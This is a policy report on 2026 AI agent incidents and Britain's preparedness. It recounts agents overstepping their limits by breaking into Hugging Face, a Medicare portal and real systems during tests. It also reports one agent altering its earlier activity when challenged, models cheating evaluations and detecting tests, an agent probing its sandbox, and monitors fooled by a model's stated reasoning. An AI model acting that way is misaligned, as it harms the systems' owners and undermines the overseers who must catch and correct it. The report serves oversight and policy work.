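Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in late September. It was the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to Australian government systems. The government said that the agent had not accessed any personal information, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the data "not particularly sensitive". He compared the portal to something behind a low fence, which the agent had climbed without being asked. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. That report dates the breach to 18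 July, but the tabled documents and TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) date it to June.

### The dispute over causes

The British government gave its interpretation of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute on 7 September in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (HCWS314). In it, Narayan (2026) acknowledged that the incidents showed how AI capabilities could advance faster than safeguards. But he stressed that all of them arose in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately reduced. He added that some of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, and that some models had been told they were in a simulation. He concluded that existing best practice in security, together with comprehensive monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents".

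*When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a blog post by McKerchar for the security company Sophos, argues that the OpenAI case was more about containment than about a new kind of attacker, and that Anthropic's disclosure taught the same lessons. The developers' own evidence gives this reading considerable support. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the break-in were among those 198. When OpenAI repeated the tests with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

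Anthropic's first explanation also resembled the minister's. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it took them for part of the simulation. The company based this on the models' chain of thought, the text that a model writes while working through a problem. It withdrew the explanation in September, after experiments in which researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. With clearer signs that its surroundings were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of the model that were shown the same computer outputs without the earlier history were also much more likely to recognise a real system.

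Anthropic concluded that the models had shown two faults, both of which it had seen before in milder forms. They were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and, in its own four incidents, no attempt to hide evidence. In the British case, however, the agent altered its earlier activity after someone challenged it.

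Comparisons between models are the best evidence that the test conditions do not fully explain the agents' behaviour. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The set-up was the same, so the difference must come from the models. The 30% is hard to interpret, however, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. In the British tests, five models did not overstep at all, although some of them may have been less capable. Misconfigured instructions made some of the British tasks look impossible, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

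The two readings are compatible, because one concerns how to prevent such incidents and the other why the agents behaved as they did. Narayan is probably right that better containment and monitoring would have stopped these incidents, but that is less reassuring about future ones. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws to get past their isolation, so his claim depends heavily on monitoring in that case. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but it improved that monitoring with the incident in mind. Best practice also works only if organisations follow it, and the government's own specialist testers had not. The minister himself added that the standard of containment would have to rise as models improve.

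The Australian case became public after his statement and weakens one of its reassurances. Anthropic had judged such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. The Medicare case shows that an agent can resort to hacking when its task is to look up health spending. It does not refute Anthropic's judgement, because the agent came from a different company and lacked the usual safeguards.

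### Late detection

Noticing that an agent needed to be stopped was often harder than stopping it. The table shows how long some of the activity continued before anyone recognised it.

| Incident | Activity began | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 attack | January 2026 | Anthropic, searching old transcripts in August |
| Messages between OpenAI's agents | 12 May | An OpenAI team saw some of the activity in late May, but the incident responders did not grasp its significance in July |
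| Medicare portal breach | 19 June | OpenAI, reviewing old runs, by 12 August |
| Hugging Face break-in | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, after a security alert on 19 July |
| AI Security Institute test | 25 July | The institute's general security monitoring, on 28 July |

In the British case, a system that watches for unusual network traffic raised the alert, since the institute had no monitoring designed to follow the test itself. The activity could have continued for longer if the agent had sent its data by a less conspicuous route. OpenAI was running monitors that read models' reasoning on many other projects, but not on these tests. Ollie Whitehouse, the National Cyber Security Centre's technical chief, responded to the institute's disclosure by calling for real-time oversight and warning that detection after the fact "will not be enough". Ciaran Martin, a former head of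 the centre, considered this the most important part of Whitehouse's statement and complained that the press had preferred the part about the power of AI.

Monitoring can fail if it relies on what a model writes about its intentions. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's repeated, mistaken statements that it was in a simulation as true. The company's live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behaviour reliably. Officials who ask whether a developer monitors its agents should also ask what the monitors check and whether they can interrupt a run.

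Another problem is that governments may hear about an incident only if a company chooses to tell them. Australia's security agencies did not detect the Medicare breach. OpenAI reported it on 10 September, about four weeks after recording it internally, by emailing an address that accepts security tips from the public. Information Age found that staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. Ministers were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September. OpenAI caused much of the delay, but a government without a designated contact for such reports will lose more time.

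Britain has since committed money to a capability for responding to agent incidents, but developers there still have no general duty to report them. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's framework, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and weak controls on how developers use models before release.

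A reporting duty could still miss cases like these, depending on its wording. In the United States, two members of Congress cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for the AI Kill Switch Act, which they introduced on 23 July. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the bill requires reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). That would exempt the incident the sponsors cited. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so the exemption may be an oversight.

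## How Britain's national risk assessments treat AI

Many governments keep a national risk register, a list of possible disasters that officials rank by likelihood and severity. Britain has a classified one, the National Security Risk Assessment, which departments and local emergency planners use, and a public version, the National Risk Register. The government's page for *National Risk Register 2026* (UK Government, 2026) dates the newest edition to 14 July 2026, eleven days before agents at the AI Security Institute began acting against real people and organisations. AI appears in that edition mainly as something that makes other emergencies worse.

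### How officials rank a risk

The department responsible for a subject first writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) defines as the worst plausible version of an event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off services such as electricity for several weeks.

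Officials then estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a fixed period. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains that officials use data, modelling and expert analysis for accidents and natural hazards. For malicious acts, they weigh the attacker's intent against the attacker's capability and the target's vulnerability. Both methods produce a percentage, which officials convert to a score from 1 (below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%).

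The scenario also gets an impact score from 1 to 5, which covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic damage and disruption to essential services. Outside experts challenge the assessment, and officials plot the result on a grid of likelihood against impact. Each extra point for likelihood means an event is roughly five times as probable. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood (a 5–25% chance within five years) and 5 for impact. This makes it one of the most serious of the register's 95 risks and scenarios.

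### AI as a chronic risk

The National Risk Register covers acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack. The government classes AI, like climate change, as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. It removed chronic risks from the register in 2023 and published a separate assessment of 26 of them, the *Chronic risks analysis*, in July 2025.

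AI therefore affects the register indirectly, because departments updating an acute risk must show how chronic risks such as AI could contribute to it. The guide notes, for example, that AI makes cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. The government added seven risks in 2026, four of which concern digital systems: cyber attacks on water infrastructure, cyber attacks on data infrastructure, other disruption to data infrastructure, and a broad "digital resilience failure" that draws on the global IT outage of July 2024 (Defence Online, 2026). None of the seven is a loss-of-control scenario. An MP had asked in February whether the next edition would include one. Dan Jarvis, who later co-wrote the April letter to businesses, replied that all risks were under review and that the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk.

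Classifying AI as a chronic risk is sensible because governments deal with such risks through years of policy, which suits many of AI's possible effects on employment and public trust. But AI can also cause sudden emergencies. The incidents of summer 2026 meet the government's definition of an acute event, since each was discrete and needed a quick response. The Cabinet Office acknowledged in 2023 that advances in AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks".

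Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that a register doesn't need to list every cause. It is meant to help officials plan for consequences that many emergencies share, such as a loss of power or a large number of casualties. This works well for many AI harms, since a hospital needs the same backup generators whether a storm, a foreign state or an AI agent has cut off its electricity. It works less well when the cause is still active. Engineers can repair the grid once a storm has passed, but an AI agent that is still running might undo their work, and a plan for power cuts won't cover how to find the agent or who can shut it down.

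### Threats without intent

The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has described AI itself as a possible future threat. In his annual threat update on 16 October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum spoke of potential risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". According to a House of Lords Library briefing, he said that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios and was broadly optimistic about technology. But he thought it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, even if it never "means" to.

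His remark about intent points to a practical problem with the register, because officials estimate the likelihood of an attack partly from what the attacker wants. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal had the ability to attack and a vulnerable target, but no known wish to hurt anyone. Treating such an event as an accident isn't much easier, because officials lack the decades of records they have for floods.

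The US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment treats AI mainly as an area of competition between states. This focus is natural for agencies that watch foreign governments, but it gives their analysts little reason to study American companies' models, which were the ones involved in the 2026 incidents.

### The two-year horizon and the likelihood floor

Some critics think the assessment's rules exclude sudden AI crises altogether. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) that the classified assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in a year. Official documents support only part of this claim.

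*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee report on the whole system, found that officials chose which risks to include by their likelihood over the next two years. By 2023 the government had extended the period to five years for non-malicious risks but kept two years for malicious ones, which can change more quickly. The 2026 guide gives the same periods. The critics' objection to the two-year limit therefore still applies to AI-assisted attacks, but no longer to accidents. Even five years is short if the preparations include new laws or laboratories. But the horizon is not the main reason AI crises are missing from the assessments, since AI agents have already broken into real systems.

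The likelihood floor of one in 100,000 a year is harder to confirm, because neither the 2026 guide nor the 2023 methodology mentions it. Their lowest likelihood band covers anything below 0.2% over five years, although the exclusion of "highly unlikely extremes" could have a similar effect to a floor. A 0.2% chance over five years is about one in 2,500 a year, so the floor would remove only events at least 40 times rarer than that. Mengesha and colleagues themselves note that some forecasts put severe AI risks well above the floor. Officials who accepted those forecasts could add an AI catastrophe to the assessment without changing any rule, but they would first have to decide which forecast to believe.

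### Ranking a risk that nobody can estimate

Suppose an AI disaster would kill 100,000 people, and estimates of its annual probability range from one in a million to one in a hundred. Multiplying the deaths by the probability gives the expected toll, the average number of deaths per year over a very long period. The table also shows how each estimate would score on the register's five-year scale.

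| Yearly probability | Expected deaths a year | Chance within five years | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.0005% | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.5% | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 4.9% | 3 |

Every row describes the same disaster, but its rank depends on which estimate is used, and the estimates are guesses. A minister could reasonably ignore the disaster on the lowest estimate, but on the highest it is only one column below a pandemic.

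Averaging the estimates doesn't help much, because the result depends mostly on how far officials trust the most worried experts. If they gave the highest and lowest estimates equal weight, the expected toll would be about 500 deaths a year, nearly all of it due to the higher one. If they gave the higher estimate a weight of only 1%, the toll would fall to about 10. The register shows uncertainty with lines through each point on the grid, which indicate how far its scores might move. But the Treasury can't use a line across three columns to decide whether to fund AI preparedness before flood defences.

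Planners call this situation deep uncertainty, and the British system was known to handle it poorly before anyone applied the point to frontier AI. Hilton told the Lords committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that the country was probably poorly prepared for risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate. Fraud and routine cyber attacks are less affected by this problem because they happen often enough to count, so ranking them is still useful.

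### Pandemic influenza and the limits of one scenario

Mengesha and colleagues write that pandemic influenza topped the register from 2008 to 2020, but that the preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. The 2017 register had a separate entry for emerging infectious diseases, including new coronaviruses. According to the House of Lords committee, influenza and emerging diseases had the same likelihood score, but officials estimated that an influenza pandemic might kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, while an emerging disease might cause "up to 100 fatalities". By 18 November 2021 the United Kingdom had recorded 166,730 deaths from COVID-19.

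The government had correctly judged a pandemic to be among the greatest dangers it faced, but planned for only one kind. Roger Hargreaves, the official who ran the risk assessment, told the committee that there had been "absolute consensus" that a pandemic would mean influenza. The public inquiry into COVID-19 found in its first report, in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on a single reasonable worst case.

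But a better choice of scenario would not have been enough. In 2016 the government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which showed that the country's plans were insufficient for a severe one. Exercise Alice, the same year, rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, and raised questions about quarantine and protective equipment that became urgent in 2020. The committee found that the government had not acted on the central lessons of Cygnus by the time COVID-19 arrived.

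Given this history, critics should be cautious about asking for a single "AI crisis" entry. If every department planned for a rogue model escaping from one company's data centre, they might be no better prepared for thousands of small agents disrupting payments.

### Why registers are still useful

The strongest practical argument for a register is that it makes someone responsible for each risk. Each risk has a lead government department, and its minister is accountable for preparing the country. Otherwise, a danger that affects energy, health and policing could have no department responsible for it. Using the same scales for every risk also lets officials roughly compare a flood with a cyber attack.

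AI gets less of this benefit because it has no acute entry of its own. Since 2023, a Central AI Risk Function in the technology department has coordinated work on reducing AI risks, including loss of control, but coordinating policy is different from leading an emergency response. Mengesha and colleagues found that the government had not named anyone to work out, across departments, what capabilities it would need in an AI crisis. Adding several acute AI entries would force the government to choose lead departments, even if the entries' likelihood scores were little more than guesses.

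Making one department responsible for a risk doesn't guarantee that the government is prepared for it. Before COVID-19, the health department led on pandemics, and witnesses told the Lords committee that some other departments had done almost no planning for one. The Cabinet Office team that oversaw the system had no power to audit departments' plans.

### Five worlds in 2030

Two newer exercises address parts of the problem. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published on 15 June 2026, describes five possible worlds and deliberately gives none of them a probability. The office argues that collecting more data cannot resolve deep uncertainty, so it is more useful to test policies against several futures than to plan for only one.

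The office first built a set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They identified five questions that were important and very uncertain, and gave each two extreme answers, which made 32 combinations. After they removed the incoherent ones, 13 were left, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 version keeps the method but rewrites the scenarios, using six questions about AI's capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation.

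| World | AI's abilities | Security score (5 is safest) | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | 4 | Limited adoption; defences generally keep pace with attacks |
| Open Frontier | The same as Slow Burn | 2 | Open-weight models nearly match closed ones; attackers generally outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | 5 | Allies share safety standards; people stay involved in most tasks |
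| Transformation Economy | The same as Augmented Growth | 4 | Two US companies dominate; unemployment reaches recession levels |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 1 | An arms race; the leading system hides its goals and controls critical systems |

A department can check a policy against each of the five worlds to find where it would fail. Suppose the policy is that British specialists test every leading model before its release. In Transformation Economy, they would need the cooperation of two American companies. In Open Frontier, they would face many developers in several countries, and users could remove a model's safeguards after the test. In Take-Off, the US government would give close allies only limited access to the systems, several months after it had them itself. The policy therefore needs a fallback for at least two of the five worlds, and officials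 can see this without agreeing on how likely those worlds are.

The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that departments can use them to compare policies. They are also not official policy, which may be why they can describe an AI system covertly resisting human control, while the register has no entry for this. Even the calmer scenarios may be too optimistic. In Slow Burn, agents in 2030 still surprise their operators by deleting emails or documents, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than a month after the report came out.

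Mengesha and colleagues make a different criticism, that the report explores possible worlds without working out what the government must be able to do in them. The report gives instructions for working this out, but each department has to carry them out for itself.

### Testing what the government can do

The other exercise, the National Capabilities Assessment, examines whether the government could respond to an emergency, not how likely one is. The 2026 assessment covered 23 response capabilities, which are specific things a government must be able to do in a crisis. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), a progress report published with the new register, says that for the first time the government set up a dedicated team to challenge the findings. The assessment is internal, but the report says officials are now dealing with "systemic findings", which suggests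 that the weaknesses were not confined to one or two capabilities.

This approach avoids much of the argument about probability. Officials can check whether anyone has the legal power to shut down a data centre without knowing how often they will need it. But the assessment measures preparedness against the government's reasonable worst cases, so it has the same gaps they do. If none of these cases involves an AI agent that people cannot stop, a department could pass the assessment without knowing how to stop one. Mengesha and colleagues propose filling this gap by scoring capabilities against a wide range of AI scenarios.

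The government is also reviewing the method behind the classified assessment, partly to consider several scenarios for each risk, and plans to apply the results from 2027. Using several scenarios would address the COVID-19 Inquiry's criticism of relying on a single worst case. It will do little to improve how the assessment covers AI unless at least one of the new scenarios treats AI as the cause of an emergency.

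## Britain's AI Security Institute and its plans for AI incidents

Officials who compile Britain's risk register have to guess how likely an AI disaster is, but the government can at least measure what current models do. Its own laboratory, the AI Security Institute, tests leading models, often before their public release. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute can give such warnings only because developers voluntarily let it test their models.

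### Staff, money and access

Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and its staff began testing models that November. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* to the renamed institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence, where flaws in the models could themselves endanger national security. The new name suggests a narrower remit than the institute has in practice, since its researchers still study political persuasion and emotional dependence on chatbots alongside cyber attacks and weapons.

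The institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. By October 2026 it had more than a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). It gives away its testing software and, with outside partners, has raised £27 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. Its own budget is hard to isolate because the £500 million that the latest Budget provided for testing frontier AI also has to cover AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

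Access to unreleased models began with a voluntary agreement at the Bletchley summit in 2023. A year later the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The institute has since expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind and formed one with Microsoft. No British law requires these companies to provide a model or to wait for the test results before releasing it.

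### How a test becomes a warning

The institute's cyber security tests show how the method works. Staff choose tasks that a computer can mark, such as finding a flaw in a program or getting past an encryption check, and grade the difficulty of each on two scales. The first has four levels of experience, from novice to expert. An apprentice task needs less than a year's experience, and an expert task usually needs more than ten. The second scale is the time specialists estimate a human expert would need.

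Each model attempts every task, usually ten times, because it can fail at a task it completed on an earlier attempt. Models tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so staff can work out the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. They plot the best result so far against the date and measure how quickly it rises.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gave the first public results. Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and in 2025 one model completed an expert-level task for the first time. The length of the tasks that models could complete grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The institute estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months, which it regarded as an upper bound on the doubling time.

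By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then are improving even faster, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). If models could complete one-hour tasks today, then after *m* months they would be able to complete tasks lasting 2^(*m*/*d*) hours, where *d* is the doubling time in months.

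| Months from now | Task length if it doubles every 8 months | Task length if it doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 10 | 2.4 hours | 4 hours |
| 20 | 5.7 hours | 16 hours |
| 40 | 32 hours | 256 hours |

The table is a calculation, not a forecast, and the institute warned readers not to treat its trends as forecasts either. But a minister can use the same calculation to estimate how much time there is to prepare. If hospitals need better defences before a model can carry out a 40-hour hacking task, they have until the length of task a model can complete has doubled about 5.3 times, which would take 43 months at the older rate and 27 months at the newer one.

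The doubling time also depends on the limit testers normally set on how much computing power an agent may use on a task. In 2026 the institute found that raising this limit changed both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress, so two trends are comparable only if their limits were similar. A model described as able to do a one-hour task also fails at it half the time, which matters much more to a criminal who needs to stay unnoticed than to one who can try again.

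Biology has no equivalent scale of hours, so the institute compares models with people. It set more than 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry. Specialists with doctorates scored between 38% and 48%, and models overtook them in biology in early 2024. In another study, people without scientific training tried to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those using AI as for those using only the internet.

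That result doesn't contradict the trial of 153 novices, in which AI made no significant difference, because the trial tested whether people could do the work, not whether they could write feasible instructions for it. Together, the two studies suggest that by 2025 AI had made experiments much easier to plan but not much easier to carry out. A ministry that saw only the study of written instructions would probably overestimate the danger from beginners.

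### From what models can do to what they will do

By 2026 the institute was paying more attention to how models behave when nobody has asked them to cause harm. In late 2025 it had reported that models passed 60% of its self-replication tests, up from 5% in 2023. These tests measure a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers. Models could also deliberately underperform when told to, but the institute had seen no model attempt either behavior without being prompted.

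In September 2026 the AI Security Institute published a simulation based on a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people install. In the simulation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks without authorisation more often than the company's earlier models. The institute had reason to run this test because agents in one of its own evaluations had attacked real people and organisations in July.

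Ministers also need to know how soon a dangerous ability will be available to everyone. In 2026, the institute found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If the newer gap holds, defenders will have about half a year after a warning about a restricted model before anyone can download a similar one.

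### Testing with other governments

Several other countries have similar institutes, and they compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In a joint exercise in 2025, members tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber security threats. They met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice. They want a result from one country to mean the same thing in another, which is difficult because changing the computing limit alone can alter a score.

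Britain also works with individual countries. It has an agreement with Australia's institute to share research findings and issued a joint statement with Germany in June. In July, British and American testers published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and concluded that it trailed the leading closed American models at cyber tasks. Such cooperation means smaller countries don't have to repeat every test. The network develops measurement methods but has no rules for developers.

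### AI systems that help build their successors

De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as the institute's directors. The letter was dated 29 November, and the government published it the next day. It was mainly about the use of AI to develop AI.

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, defines AI R&D automation as handing research work to AI systems, which already write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Better AI can do more of this research, which can in turn produce better AI. If the process ever needed no human intervention, it would be recursive self-improvement.

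The institute sees two dangers in AI systems doing more of the work of AI research. Faster progress could bring forward abilities that help attackers, leaving less time to measure them and develop safeguards. Each generation of AI would also have more influence over the next, so an unnoticed fault in one model might affect its successor. The institute also expects some things to slow progress, such as the time and computer chips that experiments require, however many AI agents are proposing them.

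ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, sets out the letter's figures. OpenAI told the institute that each of its researchers now directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, compared with half a day at the start of the year. Agents complete nearly half of the research tasks lasting several hours without human help. Anthropic reported that AI leads 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. METR, using internal company data, estimated that models are improving about twice as fast as before as a result.

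These figures vary in quality. Hours of agent work measure effort, not results, since an agent can work for a long time on a bad idea. Anthropic explained in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development that its 26% figure is based on ratings by its own models. METR's estimate is the most relevant because it concerns the speed of progress, but it too depends on what the companies disclosed. The government has few independent ways to check whether AI research is speeding up, and it would rely on the same sources to learn of a slowdown.

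The letter also contained evidence about supervision. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged around 100,000 transcripts, of which people read about 50, or one in 2,000. When GPT-6.2 Astra monitored another model, it missed 19% of known rule violations, and 51% when it could also read that model's written reasoning. Reading the reasoning seems to have made the monitor easier to persuade. Some of Anthropic's monitors had failed in a similar way with Mythos 5.

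The Straits Times reported that the directors concluded that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The directors believed that AI could outpace oversight, but added that they "remain highly uncertain". Burnham used stronger language in public, telling MPs that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". Some news reports attributed that phrase to the letter, but in the transcript Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, it comes after the quotation from the letter ends and appears to be the prime minister's own comment.

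### What the government did in 2026

The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce leads the government's wider work on AI's risks and benefits. The government has also committed £115 million to AI biosecurity and a capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) sets out further measures that ministers announced on 12 October. The government promised to extend two pilot projects that had used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute had begun to study how to respond when an AI agent causes a serious incident. Officials expect such an incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are used to. Officials also agreed to look at how organisations could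 report near misses, and to support AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a system.

Burnham went further on 30 November, the day the government published the letter. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a proposed international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". Britain is about to take over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, and Burnham wants its members to agree to four principles:

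- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might work inside the companies' laboratories. This would help with the weakness in the letter's evidence, because experts on site could see how much research AI was doing, rather than rely on the developers' summaries.

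The table separates what existed in early December from what the government had only promised.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Testing by the AI Security Institute | Operating, by agreement with developers |
| AI to find flaws in government systems | Two pilots under way; extension announced |
| Response to agent incidents | Money committed; the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre are still working out the method |
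| Reporting of near misses | Under study |
| £500 million for testing and defence | In the Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review |
| Cabinet committee on AI | Announced on 30 November |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Due on 9 December |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law |
| Manchester Compact | A proposal for the G20 in 2027 |

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the only legislation on the list. It would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and IT providers, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would not cover government services. After the attack on the benefits department, ministers promised only an amendment committing them to review whether it should.

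The Bill's relevance to frontier AI is uncertain. In October, ministers said they would "explore" strengthening it against AI risks, including loss of control, and would work out the details with Parliament and technical experts. The duties announced so far apply to organisations that an attack could disrupt. They would help a hospital recover from an attack by a rogue agent, but would not necessarily require the agent's developer to report losing control of it.

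The timetable for the Manchester Compact is also slow compared with the pace of AI development. Barker (2026) notes in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that the Manchester summit will not take place until November 2027. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow roughly fivefold in the year before the leaders met. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Governments could discuss those standards well before they agreed on a treaty or compact, so the standards are the more useful part of the plan in the short term.

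Some of the official advice was practical, such as Narayan's suggestion on 2 December that people open a second bank account in case an attack made the first one unavailable.

### If a developer refuses access

MPs have worried for years that companies might stop cooperating. Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that the Commons science committee was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute could not get unreleased models, despite what the companies had agreed at Bletchley. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, which led to questions in Parliament, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. In a letter published by UK Parliament that month, the committee's chair asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face break-in.

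The arrangement has held up better than these reports suggest. By 12 October the institute was testing the latest generation of models, after working with developers and the US government. Companies benefit from the tests because the institute's staff find weaknesses in the companies' safeguards and can draw on the security services' expertise. A legal demand for access might make companies less open, so that the institute would get the models but less of the informal help it needs to test them well.

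But companies that do share information can still choose what to leave out. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the industry had told him governments needed to intervene. Their concern is useful to him, but a company that worries about the whole industry may still withhold information about its own model.

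In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of legal powers over access as a gap in Britain's framework. It also noted that firms outside British jurisdiction make most of the leading models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer could respond by releasing it elsewhere first. A legal power would therefore be more useful for models that companies want to sell to British customers than for those they keep for their own research.

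Those internal models matter more now than when the institute began. According to ai-monitor, the letter described companies using their strongest models internally for months to develop the next generation before any government tester or member of the public had access. Testing a model shortly before release would be too late to prevent harm during those months. After the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the case for giving government testers access before companies use a model internally no longer depends on a hypothetical danger.

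### When a model recognises the test

In the institute's evaluations, GPT-6.2 Astra detected in 85% of runs that it was being tested, although staff had tried to disguise the tests. A model that detects a test could behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide an ability.

Other results from 2026 show how hard it is to design a reliable test. The institute found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. In April the institute placed an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform. The agent worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of one of the people running the platform and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

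Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters more for some tests than for others. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown the necessary skill, whether or not it knew the network was simulated. Good behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence, since the model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test. Officials can therefore trust the institute's warnings more than its reassurances. The institute acknowledges that its results may underestimate what models can do.

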